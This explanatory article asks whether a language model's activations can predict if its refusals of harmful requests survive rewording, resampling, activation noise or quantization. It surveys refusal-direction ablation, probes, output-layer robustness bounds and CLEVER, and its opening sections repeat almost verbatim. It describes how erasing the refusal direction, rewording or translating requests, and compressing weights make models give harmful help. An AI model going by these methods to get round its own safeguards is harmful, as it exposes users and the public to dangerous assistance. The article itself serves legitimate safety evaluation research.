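# Activation geometry as a safety signal: can a language model's internal states show whether its response will hold?

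## Activations, perturbations and what a safety signal must predict

A large language model turns text into numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. At each layer, the model computes a vector for every position in the text, which can have several thousand entries. These vectors are the model's activations. Activation geometry is their arrangement: the distances and angles between them, the directions in which they differ, and the regions where they cluster. Some AI safety researchers use it as a safety signal, a number computed from a model's internals to judge whether its behaviour is or will be safe.

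Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and they check the training by sending such requests and reading the replies. A refusal in one of these tests is limited evidence that the model would refuse the same request if it were reworded or sent again, or after someone compressed the model to fit a cheaper machine. If fragile refusals had different internal activations from solid ones, a developer could identify the fragile ones without trying every variation. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a refusal that holds.

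### From a request to a reply

Suppose a user sends "How do I pick a lock?" to Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights (the numbers set in training). A chat template first adds markers for the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's, and software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector of 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers then process these vectors in turn. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step transforms each position separately. Each step adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can remain available to a late one. This running vector is called the residual stream.

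At the last position the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Imagine that only two tokens matter: "I", which would begin "I can't help with that", with a logit of 3, and "To", which would begin a set of instructions, with a logit of 1. A formula called the softmax turns these into probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the gap counts:

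P("I") = e^(3/T) / (e^(3/T) + e^(1/T))

At T = 1, the reply begins with the refusal 88% of the time and with the instructions 12% of the time. At T = 0.5, these figures are 98% and 2%. At T = 0, by convention, the program always takes the highest-scoring token. The program appends the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

The activations on the prompt are the same whichever token the program draws next, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. So a signal read from the prompt can at best indicate the odds of a refusal, and cannot identify the one run in eight that gives the opposite result.

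### Directions, boundaries and margins

An invented example with two coordinates is enough to show how researchers compute a score from activations. In it, activations for harmful requests are 2 units to the right of those for harmless ones, and a request's length shifts its activation diagonally.

| Request | Activation | Score along the difference of means | Margin from the probe's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
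| Harmful, long | (3, 2) | 3 | +0.71 |
| Harmful, short | (−1, −2) | −1 | +0.71 |
| Harmless, long | (1, 2) | 1 | −0.71 |
| Harmless, short | (−3, −2) | −3 | −0.71 |

The harmful pair averages (1, 0) and the harmless pair (−1, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (2, 0), a direction along the first axis, and each request's score is its position on that axis. The short harmful request scores below the long harmless one, but in the other three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairings, the harmful request scores higher. That share, 0.75, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and a value below 0.5 means that negative cases tend to score above positive ones.

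A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, often by logistic regression, does better here. On these four points, its boundary would be the line where the two coordinates are equal. That line separates every harmful request from every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1. The margin is a point's signed distance to the line, (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

The difference of means and logistic regression disagree because length interferes with the direction of interest, and logistic regression tilts its boundary to cancel the interference. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this effect for true and false statements and tests how it affects interventions on the model. Its experiments added each kind of direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements and scored the result on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements true as confidently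 as it did real truths. With directions derived from statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two classified statements about equally well. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that this pattern is not general. On Llama 3.1 8B, logistic regression detected better and the difference of means steered better for deception and for high-stakes situations, but the reverse was true for sycophancy.

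A margin is of little use for judging reliability unless the boundary is specified. The 0.71 in the table is the distance to the probe's line, which plays no part in the model's own computation. In the lock-picking example, the first token depends on the 2-point gap between the logits. A probe's margin may track that gap closely or hardly at all, so the relationship has to be measured.

### The refusal direction

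Arditi and colleagues introduced the refusal direction in 2024. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones, then scaled the resulting vector to length 1 to get r̂. To erase the direction from an activation h, they computed h − (h·r̂)r̂, which removes only the part of h that lies along r̂. In the toy example, this would set the first coordinate to zero. Across 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing a single direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

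This is causal evidence, which a probe's accuracy cannot provide, but it comes from a large intervention. Even if removing the whole direction eliminates refusals, a refusal that scores slightly lower along it isn't necessarily slightly more likely to fail.

Later work also complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions in 2025, and that any direction in these cones could mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds them geometrically distinct, yet pushing activations along them produced a shared trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B,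 an open model from OpenAI, and did not find a single direction that controlled refusal. The direction taken at the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals on new requests. Another removed 88% of them, but only by making the model's text incoherent.

The token position of the activation also matters. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the last token of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the template markers after it cluster by whether the model refuses. Deleting those markers cut Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%. A signal taken one or two tokens too early may therefore measure whether the model represents the request as harmful, but not whether it will refuse.

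### Four ways to disturb a response

When a user rewords the request, the new tokens change the activations at every layer, often by a lot, even if the meaning stays the same.

Random sampling can change a response without changing the prompt's activations. It matters when candidate tokens have similar probabilities, and its effect compounds because the model computes each new token from text that includes the tokens already sampled.

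An experimenter can change the activations directly by adding noise or a chosen direction partway through the computation. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), for example, adds Gaussian noise scaled to a set fraction of the activations' standard deviation, such as 0.08 or 0.10. A chat user cannot do this, so such an experiment usually stands in for some other disturbance, which the reader needs to identify.

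Finally, somebody can change the weights, for example by further training or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. On every future run, the same prompt then produces different activations than it did in the original model.

Surviving one of these perturbations is weak evidence of surviving the others. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has only about 1/64 of its length along any particular direction, so a refusal can survive a lot of random noise and still fail under a much smaller push along the refusal direction. Two changes to the weights can differ in the same way. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reviews a comparison by Razan and Shivam in which evenly spread weight noise reversed fewer refusals than real 4-bit rounding error did. The same review cites an audit by Kadadekar in which some compressed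 versions changed refusal rates by up to 57 percentage points, while no version in one 4-bit format changed them by more than 3. Razan and Shivam's comparison also gives some reason for optimism about predicting failures, because the refusals that broke were the ones with the smallest first-token margins at full precision.

### How often refusals fail to hold

Predicting whether a refusal will hold is useful because refusals change fairly often, at least in the models that researchers have tested most closely. In *The Instability of Safety*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified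 each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

Between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label across the 20 runs. Some of this variation comes from how partial help is classified. When Larsen merged partial help into compliance, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8%, and when it was merged into refusal, the rate fell to 11.4%. Labels for copyright requests were unusually unstable, with 89.3% of these requests below 80% agreement, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. So some of the instability, though far from all of it, involves requests whose harm is debatable.

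The judge also adds noise. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies at temperature 0 to 154 requests, but the judge labelled those replies inconsistently for 9 of the requests. For Llama, this happened for 1 of 643 such requests. Larsen also recomputed the results for the two models that both Claude and a second judge had scored, using only replies on which the judges agreed. The flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This restriction can discard real borderline behaviour as well as the judge's mistakes, so the drop can't be attributed to judge error alone.

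Larsen then tested whether the text of a request, without any activations, could predict its instability. A logistic regression on eight surface features, including word count, average word length, number of sentences and a count of alarming words such as "bomb", predicted which requests would be unstable with an AUROC of 0.73 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.78). I think this is the most useful number in the paper for judging an activation-based signal, because a signal that scored 0.73 on these requests would do no better than surface features of the text.

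## Activations, perturbations and what a safety signal must predict

A large language model turns text into numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. At each layer, the model computes a vector for every position in the text, and each vector can have several thousand entries. These vectors are the model's activations. Activation geometry is their arrangement, meaning the distances and angles between them, the directions in which they differ, and the regions where they cluster. Some AI safety researchers use it as a safety signal, a number computed from a model's internals to judge whether its behaviour is or will be safe.

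Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and they check the training by sending such requests and reading the replies. This check reveals much less about how the model would respond if the request were reworded or sent again, or if someone compressed the model to run on cheaper hardware. If the model's internal states differed between fragile and solid refusals, a developer could pick out the fragile ones without trying every variation. Whether they do differ is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a refusal that holds.

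### From a request to a reply

Suppose a user sends "How do I pick a lock?" to Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights (the numbers set by training). Software puts the request into a chat template, which marks the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector of 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers process these vectors in sequence. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step transforms each position separately. Each step adds its output to the vector at that position. This running vector is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it rather than replace it, information from an early layer can remain available to a late one.

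At the last position the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Imagine that only two tokens matter: "I", which would begin "I can't help with that", with a logit of 3, and "To", which would begin a set of instructions, with a logit of 1. A formula called the softmax turns these into probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the gap counts:

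P("I") = e^(3/T) / (e^(3/T) + e^(1/T))

At T = 1, the reply begins as a refusal 88% of the time and as instructions 12% of the time. At T = 0.5, those figures are 98% and 2%. At T = 0, by convention, the program always takes the highest-scoring token. The program appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes scores for the next token. These steps repeat until the reply is complete.

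The activations on the prompt are the same whichever token the program then samples, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. So a signal read from the prompt can at best indicate the probability of a refusal, without identifying the one run in eight that has the opposite outcome.

### Directions, boundaries and margins

An invented example with two coordinates shows how researchers turn activations into a score. In it, the activations of harmful requests are 2 units to the right of those of harmless ones, and changing a request's length moves its activation diagonally.

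| Request | Activation | Score along the difference of means | Margin from the probe's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, long | (3, 2) | 3 | +0.71 |
| Harmful, short | (−1, −2) | −1 | +0.71 |
| Harmless, long | (1, 2) | 1 | −0.71 |
| Harmless, short | (−3, −2) | −3 | −0.71 |

The two harmful requests average (1, 0) and the two harmless ones average (−1, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (2, 0), which points along the first axis, so each request's score is its position on that axis. The short harmful request scores below the long harmless one, but in the other three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairs, the harmful request scores higher. That share, 0.75, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5,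 and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank negative cases higher.

A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, often by logistic regression, does better here. On these four points, it would separate all the harmful requests from the harmless ones with the line x₁ = x₂, giving an AUROC of 1. A point's signed distance to that line, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, is its margin.

The two methods give different directions because length interferes with the direction of interest, and logistic regression tilts its boundary to cancel the interference. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this effect for true and false statements and tests how it affects steering. The experimenters added each kind of direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements. They scored the result on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements true as confidently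 as it did real truths. With directions derived from statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two classified statements about equally well. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the difference of means does not always steer better. On Llama 3.1 8B, it steered better for deception and high-stakes situations, while logistic regression detected both better, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy.

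A margin therefore means little unless we specify which boundary it is measured from. The 0.71 in the table is the distance to the probe's line, which the model doesn't use in its own computation. In the lock-picking example, the 2-point gap between the logits is what matters for the first token. A probe's margin may track that gap closely or hardly at all, and we can only find out by measuring.

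### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues introduced the refusal direction in 2024. They computed it by subtracting a model's average activation over harmless requests from its average over harmful ones. To erase the direction from an activation h, they computed h − (h·r̂)r̂, where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. This removes only the part of h that lies along r̂, so in the toy example it would set the first coordinate to zero. Across 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing a single direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

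If refusals vanish when an experimenter removes an entire direction from a model's activations, that is causal evidence, which a probe's accuracy can't provide. But removing the direction is a large intervention, and its effect doesn't show that a refusal scoring slightly lower along that direction is slightly more likely to fail.

Later work complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions in 2025, any of which could mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds them geometrically distinct, yet pushing activations along them produced a shared trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What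 the Model Knows* (2026) found no single direction that controls refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The direction taken at the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals on new requests. Another direction removed 88% of them, but only by making the model's text incoherent.

What an activation shows also depends on the token position where it is read. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the last token of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the template markers after it cluster by whether the model refuses. Deleting those markers cut Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%. A signal read before the markers may therefore reflect how harmful the request is but not whether the model will refuse it.

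### Four ways to disturb a response

When a user rewords a request, the new tokens change the activations at every layer, often by a lot, even if the meaning stays the same.

Random sampling can alter a response without changing the prompt's activations. It matters when candidate tokens have similar probabilities, and its effect compounds because the model computes each new token from text that includes the tokens already sampled.

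An experimenter can change the activations directly by adding noise or a chosen direction partway through the computation. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), for example, adds Gaussian noise whose size is a set fraction, such as 0.08 or 0.10, of the activations' own standard deviation. A chat user cannot do this, so such an experiment usually stands in for some other disturbance, and the reader needs to know which one.

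Finally, somebody can change the weights, for example by training the model further or by quantizing it, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. This changes the activations that a given prompt produces on every future run.

Surviving one of these perturbations is weak evidence that a refusal will survive the others. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any particular direction, so a refusal can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail under a much smaller push along the refusal direction. Different changes to the weights can also have different effects. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reviews a comparison by Razan and Shivam in which evenly spread weight noise reversed fewer refusals than real 4-bit rounding error did. It also cites an audit by Kadadekar in which some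 compressed versions changed refusal rates by up to 57 percentage points, while no version in one 4-bit format changed them by more than 3. In Razan and Shivam's comparison, the refusals that broke were the ones with the weakest first-token margins at full precision, which gives some support to the view that a signal measured beforehand can predict which refusals will fail.

### How often refusals fail to hold

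Predicting whether a refusal will hold is useful because refusals change fairly often, at least in the models that researchers have tested by repeating requests. For *The Instability of Safety*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for 70,080 replies in all. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

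Between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label across the 20 runs. Some of this variation comes from how partial help is classified. When Larsen counted partial help as compliance, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8%, and when it was counted as refusal, the rate fell to 11.4%. Copyright requests were especially unstable, with 89.3% of them below 80% agreement, whereas none of the 15 self-harm requests were. So part of the instability, though far from all of it, concerns requests whose harm is debatable.

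The judge also adds noise. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests at temperature 0, but the judge labelled the replies inconsistently for 9 of those requests. The same happened for 1 of 643 requests with Llama. When Larsen counted only replies on which Claude and a second judge agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5% for the two models that both judges had scored. This restriction can discard real borderline behaviour along with the judges' mistakes, so the drop is not a reliable estimate of judge error.

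Larsen then tested whether the text of a request predicts its instability. A logistic regression on eight surface features, including word count, average word length, number of sentences and a count of alarming words such as "bomb", predicted which requests would be unstable, with an AUROC of 0.73 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.78). An activation-based signal that reached 0.73 on these requests would therefore do no better than this text-only predictor.

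A stable response can also be unsafe. Larsen's stability index is the share of the 20 replies that carry the most common label, so a model that complied with a harmful request all 20 times would score the maximum of 1.0. Gemma 3 12B had the highest average index of the four models and the lowest refusal rate, 78.5%. A signal that accurately identified stable responses would include both consistent refusals and consistent compliance, and a developer would need a separate way to tell them apart.

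Sampling the same prompt more times reveals more failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran identical prompts up to 100 times and found that failure estimates usually stabilized only after 20 to 50 samples, even at temperature 0. Prompts that looked safe after three samples often failed intermittently in later ones.

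Repeating a prompt, however, is no substitute for rewording it. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of each of 370 harmful requests: the original, a paraphrase made by machine-translating it into a distant language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical framing. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 answered every version at temperature 0. A Claude model judged whether each reply gave usable harmful help, and its verdicts agreed closely with a human annotator's on a sample of 185 replies.

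Depending on the model, between 5.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 13.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of requests got a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. No single rewording was the most dangerous for every model, and most of the statistically significant effects made responses safer. Different requests failed under different wordings, which an average hides. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help on 14.9% of requests in their original wording, but on 27.8% in at least one of the five versions. Excluding versions that had drifted from the original intent lowered the 27.8% only to 25.9%.

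Zhou and colleagues also sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. None of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe, whereas 9.2% and 6.2% did under rewording, so repetition alone would have missed this instability. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of requests flipped even at temperature 0, but counted any change among three labels, tested smaller models and used a noisier judge. In Zhou's study, at least one rewording drew a new refusal for 6% to 18% of 250 harmless prompts, so the sensitivity may not be specific to safety. All nine models in the two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and rates for current models may differ.

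### Three questions for any signal

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that researchers easily confuse. An invented example shows how they differ. A detector gives four harmful requests scores of 9, 8, 6 and 5, and five harmless ones scores of 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

The signal's training label is harmful intent, which is a property of the request. The signal ranks requests by this label with an AUROC of 0.90, which most people would consider good for a detector. This means the harmful request scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request.

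The same scores can also be tested against what the model does. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to the requests that scored 8 and 5 and refuses the other two. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge rules produced a harmful answer, is 2 in 4, or 50%. If we pair each success with each failure, the success scores higher in one of the four pairs, so the AUROC for outcomes is 0.25. The scores tend to rank failed attacks above successful ones, even though they separate harmful from harmless requests quite well.

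An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts are allowed. If a model complies with a request one time in ten, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while five attempts yield at least one success 41% of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare rates that measure different things. A safety signal validated against such a rate has the same problem.

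A deployed filter must either block a request or let it through, so someone has to choose a threshold, and a fixed threshold may not keep working when scores shift. At a threshold of 5.5, the detector flags three of the four harmful requests (a true-positive rate of 75%) and one of the five harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 20%). If next month's users write differently and every score rises by 2, the ranking and the AUROC of 0.90 stay the same, but the filter flags two of the five harmless requests.

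In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found something similar with MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts at each layer. They set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts in a curated set of instructions, but it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Resetting thresholds on real-user prompts brought false alarms closer to the target across the detectors they tested. It also showed that a detector could have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks of some kinds at the new threshold.

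## Mathematical bounds on how far a hidden state can move

A mathematical bound is a distance, derived from the model's weights, that an activation can move without pushing the output past a stated limit. A detector's threshold is instead set from example prompts, so it can fail when users send different ones. A bound is easiest to derive at the last step of a language model, because only a short calculation separates the final activation, or hidden state h, from the probabilities of the next token.

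### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, derive a bound for this last step. Each token i in the vocabulary has an output embedding wᵢ, a fixed vector with as many entries as h. The token's logit is the dot product zᵢ = wᵢ·h, and its softmax probability at a temperature of 1 is

oᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose that h moves by a small amount Δh. Each logit then changes by wᵢ·Δh. If every logit rose by the same amount, the probabilities would not change at all, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. This average weights each token by its probability, which makes it equal to μ·Δh, where μ = Σⱼ oⱼwⱼ is the average embedding. For small movements,

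Δoᵢ ≈ oᵢ(wᵢ − μ)·Δh

The vectors oᵢ(wᵢ − μ) are the rows of the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each probability changes with each entry of h. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so each probability changes by at most oᵢ‖wᵢ − μ‖‖Δh‖. Squaring these limits, adding them up and taking the square root gives a limit for the whole probability vector:

‖Δo‖ ≤ ‖J‖ ‖Δh‖, where ‖J‖ = √(Σᵢ oᵢ²‖wᵢ − μ‖²)

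If a user will accept a change of up to ε in the probability vector, the inequality allows h to move by up to

ε / ‖J‖ = ε / √(Σᵢ oᵢ²‖wᵢ − μ‖²)

This radius is the Token Constraint Bound. In a small example, h is a single number and the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings +1 and −1 and probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The average embedding is 0.8, so the tokens are 0.2 and 1.8 away from it. The sum is 0.81 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 3.24 = 0.0648, and dividing ε by its square root, 0.255, gives a bound of about 3.9ε.

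The bound relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small movements, because J describes the rates of change at the current h, and those rates change as h moves. In the example, the logits are h and −h, and the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 imply that h is about 1.1. If h falls by 1.1, to zero, the tokens tie at 0.5 each, and the probability vector has moved by 0.57. The formula predicts 0.28, about half the actual movement. With ε set to 0.57, the bound would allow h to move by 2.2, twice the distance to the tie.

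A true guarantee would use the largest value of ‖J‖ anywhere in the region that h might reach. In this example that maximum is 0.71, at the tie, so the guaranteed radius is 1.4ε. For ε = 0.57 the radius is 0.8, which is short of the tie at 1.1.

Liu and colleagues set ε to 1.0 in all their experiments because they only compare relative values, which is reasonable for ranking prompts. But two probability vectors are at most about 1.41 apart, so a tolerance of 1.0 permits nearly any change, and staying within the resulting distance does not guarantee that the model's top choice will not change.

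### The distance at which the top token changes

Whether the top token changes is a simpler question, and in a linear output layer it has an exact answer. Let c be the top token and j a rival. The gap between their logits is (wᶜ − wⱼ)·h. A movement Δh can shrink the gap by at most ‖wᶜ − wⱼ‖‖Δh‖, and it achieves this when it points from c's embedding straight towards j's. The gap therefore closes at a distance of (zᶜ − zⱼ)/‖wᶜ − wⱼ‖. The top token changes at the smallest such distance over all rivals:

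d = min over j ≠ c of (zᶜ − zⱼ) / ‖wᶜ − wⱼ‖

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proved a more general result for classifiers. They divide the gap between two scores by its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the gap can change as the input moves. This gives a lower bound on how far the input must move to close the gap. In a linear layer the rate is the same everywhere, so the lower bound is also the exact distance.

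The second most likely token is not always the one that can overtake the top token with the smallest move in the hidden state. In the lock-picking example, "I" had a logit of 3 and "To" a logit of 1. If their embeddings are 4 apart, the flip distance is 2/4 = 0.5. If a third token, "Sure", has a logit of 0 and an embedding 10 away from that of "I", its logit gap is larger, but its flip distance is only 3/10 = 0.3, so it can overtake "I" with a smaller move than "To" can.

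This distance assumes that h moves in the worst possible direction. A random perturbation in 4,096 dimensions would typically have to be about 64 times longer to close the same gap. The distance also applies only at temperature 0, because random sampling can pick a rival token even if h doesn't move.

### Why indecision can look stable

The bound and the flip distance can differ greatly. Suppose that 1,000 tokens are equally likely and each embedding is at distance 1 from the average. Then ‖J‖ is √(1,000 × 0.001²) = 0.032, and the bound is about 32ε. But the logits are all equal, so an arbitrarily small push in the right direction changes the top token. The table adds two cases with embeddings of +1 and −1. Its second column is the effective vocabulary size, 1/Σoᵢ², which measures how many tokens share the probability.

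| Next-token probabilities | Effective vocabulary | Token Constraint Bound | Flip distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.4ε | 0 |
| Two tokens, 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.22 | 3.9ε | 1.1 |
| Two tokens, 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.02 | 36ε | 2.3 |
| 1,000 tokens, 0.001 each | 1,000 | 32ε | 0 |

The bound is almost the same for a nearly certain prediction as for a tie among a thousand tokens. When the prediction is nearly certain, the softmax is saturated, so small changes in the logits hardly change the probabilities. In the tie, each probability is tiny, so even doubling one barely changes the probability vector as a whole.

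This accounts for a pattern in the experiments, which used Llama 3.1 8B and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Over 309 diverse prompts, the bound correlated at 0.95 with effective vocabulary size and at −0.40 with the gap between the top two logits. Flat distributions, which have large bounds and small gaps, dominate in such a set. Liu and colleagues then modified the prompts to get 360 confident predictions. With effective vocabulary size always close to 1, its correlation with the bound fell to 0.08, while the logit gap's correlation with the bound was 0.62.

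A developer who used the bound to find fragile refusals would need to know whether each refusal was a confident prediction. Among confident predictions, a higher bound tends to mean a larger gap, but the developer could get both the gap and the flip distance without extra computation.

The researchers also tested whether the bound gives information that the probabilities don't. They held h and the probabilities fixed and moved the embeddings of the top ten rivals halfway towards the top token's embedding, or away from it by the same amount. The bound rose and fell as predicted for 90% of prompts. This confirms that the formula depends on the embeddings, which the derivation already shows, but it doesn't show whether that dependence helps to predict when a real model's answer will change.

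### Large bounds on wrong answers

The clearest evidence on that question comes from a single arithmetic problem about a man who trims branches from trees. With the original wording, the model's accuracy was 100% and the bound was 8.20. After the researchers added an irrelevant remark that he works seven days a week, accuracy fell to 0% and the bound rose to 46.97. When they also removed the worked examples and told the model to decompose the problem algebraically, accuracy stayed at 0% and the bound rose to 49,450.

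Part of the explanation may be that, on arithmetic problems, they typically computed the bound just before the first token of the final answer, after the model had written out its reasoning. By then the earlier text may have determined the answer, right or wrong, and the bound covers only this last step.

Averages over many questions also give little reason to treat a large bound as a sign of reliability. The average bound was 771.5 for MMLU questions that the model answered consistently well (90% accuracy) and 1,983 for ambiguous questions (40% accuracy). When the researchers made small changes, such as paraphrasing the questions or reordering the examples, worst-case accuracy was 80% for the first group and 15% for the second. The model was thus much less robust on the ambiguous questions, yet their average bound was larger, even though a low bound was one of the criteria for classifying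 a question as ambiguous. A few very large values could be raising these averages, and Liu and colleagues describe the table as illustrative of the trends they observed, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

The paper's best evidence for the bound is a comparison of two ways to improve prompts. When the researchers chose prompts that made the correct answer more probable, worst-case accuracy reached 40%. When they optimised for accuracy and the bound together, it reached 65%, while average accuracy was almost the same (70% and 72%). This suggests the bound could help in choosing between prompts that already work. But the bound isn't a safety signal on its own, since a model that reliably begins harmful answers with "Sure" would also have a large one. None of these experiments used harmful requests.

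A refusal also spans many tokens, each with its own hidden state and its own bound. A stable first token may do little to determine whether the model refuses, since "I" can begin "I can't help with that" or "I can explain how". Liu and colleagues tracked the bound on a task where Llama had to repeat "banana" five times and stop. The bound dipped sharply at several points, often where the second most likely token gained probability. Later in the run, it could be high and steady even while the model was stuck in an endless loop.

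### Earlier layers and the CLEVER score

Rewording a prompt changes the input to the first layer, so a bound at the last layer doesn't directly apply to it. In principle, multiplying together the most that each layer could stretch a difference extends the bound to the input. If each of 32 layers could stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5, together they could stretch it by a factor of about 430,000, and the safe distance at the input would shrink by the same factor. Few real disturbances would line up with the worst direction in every layer, so such products usually give a very loose bound, as Weng and colleagues point out.

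Their alternative, developed for image classifiers, was a score called CLEVER. It measures how steeply the gap between two class scores changes at random points around an image. It then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to estimate the steepest slope in the whole neighbourhood. Dividing the gap by this slope gives an estimate of how far the image can change before the classifier's answer changes. On large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the scores were consistent with the size of the changes that strong attacks needed.

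A successful attack shows that the safe distance is no larger than the change it made. A security guarantee needs a lower bound, a distance below which no attack can succeed, which CLEVER tries to estimate. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) gave a counterexample showing that this estimate can be larger than the true safe distance, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound.

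If small changes can easily fool a network, rounding each input value to one of 255 levels per unit before it enters makes CLEVER rate the network as extremely robust, even though it is still easy to fool. The network works almost as before, but the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps. Randomly chosen points almost never land on a jump, so every measured slope is zero.

CLEVER's theory requires a function without jumps, and the staircase has jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep but continuous ramp. If the ramps take up one millionth of the range, 1,000 random samples have about a 0.1% chance of hitting one, although the slope on a ramp is a million times that of a straight line with the same overall rise. He also argued that ordinary computers can cause the same failure, because rounding can turn a very small gradient into exactly zero. A user who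 gets a good score would have no warning that this had happened.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) with a method for networks that transform their inputs in non-differentiable ways, as the staircase does. The method computes gradients using a differentiable approximation of the transformation, and they demonstrated it on a 121-layer image classifier. It handles the staircase if the evaluator knows it is there. Goodfellow had already accepted that reasonable estimates may be possible in that case, and the method does not address his worry about failures that nobody notices.

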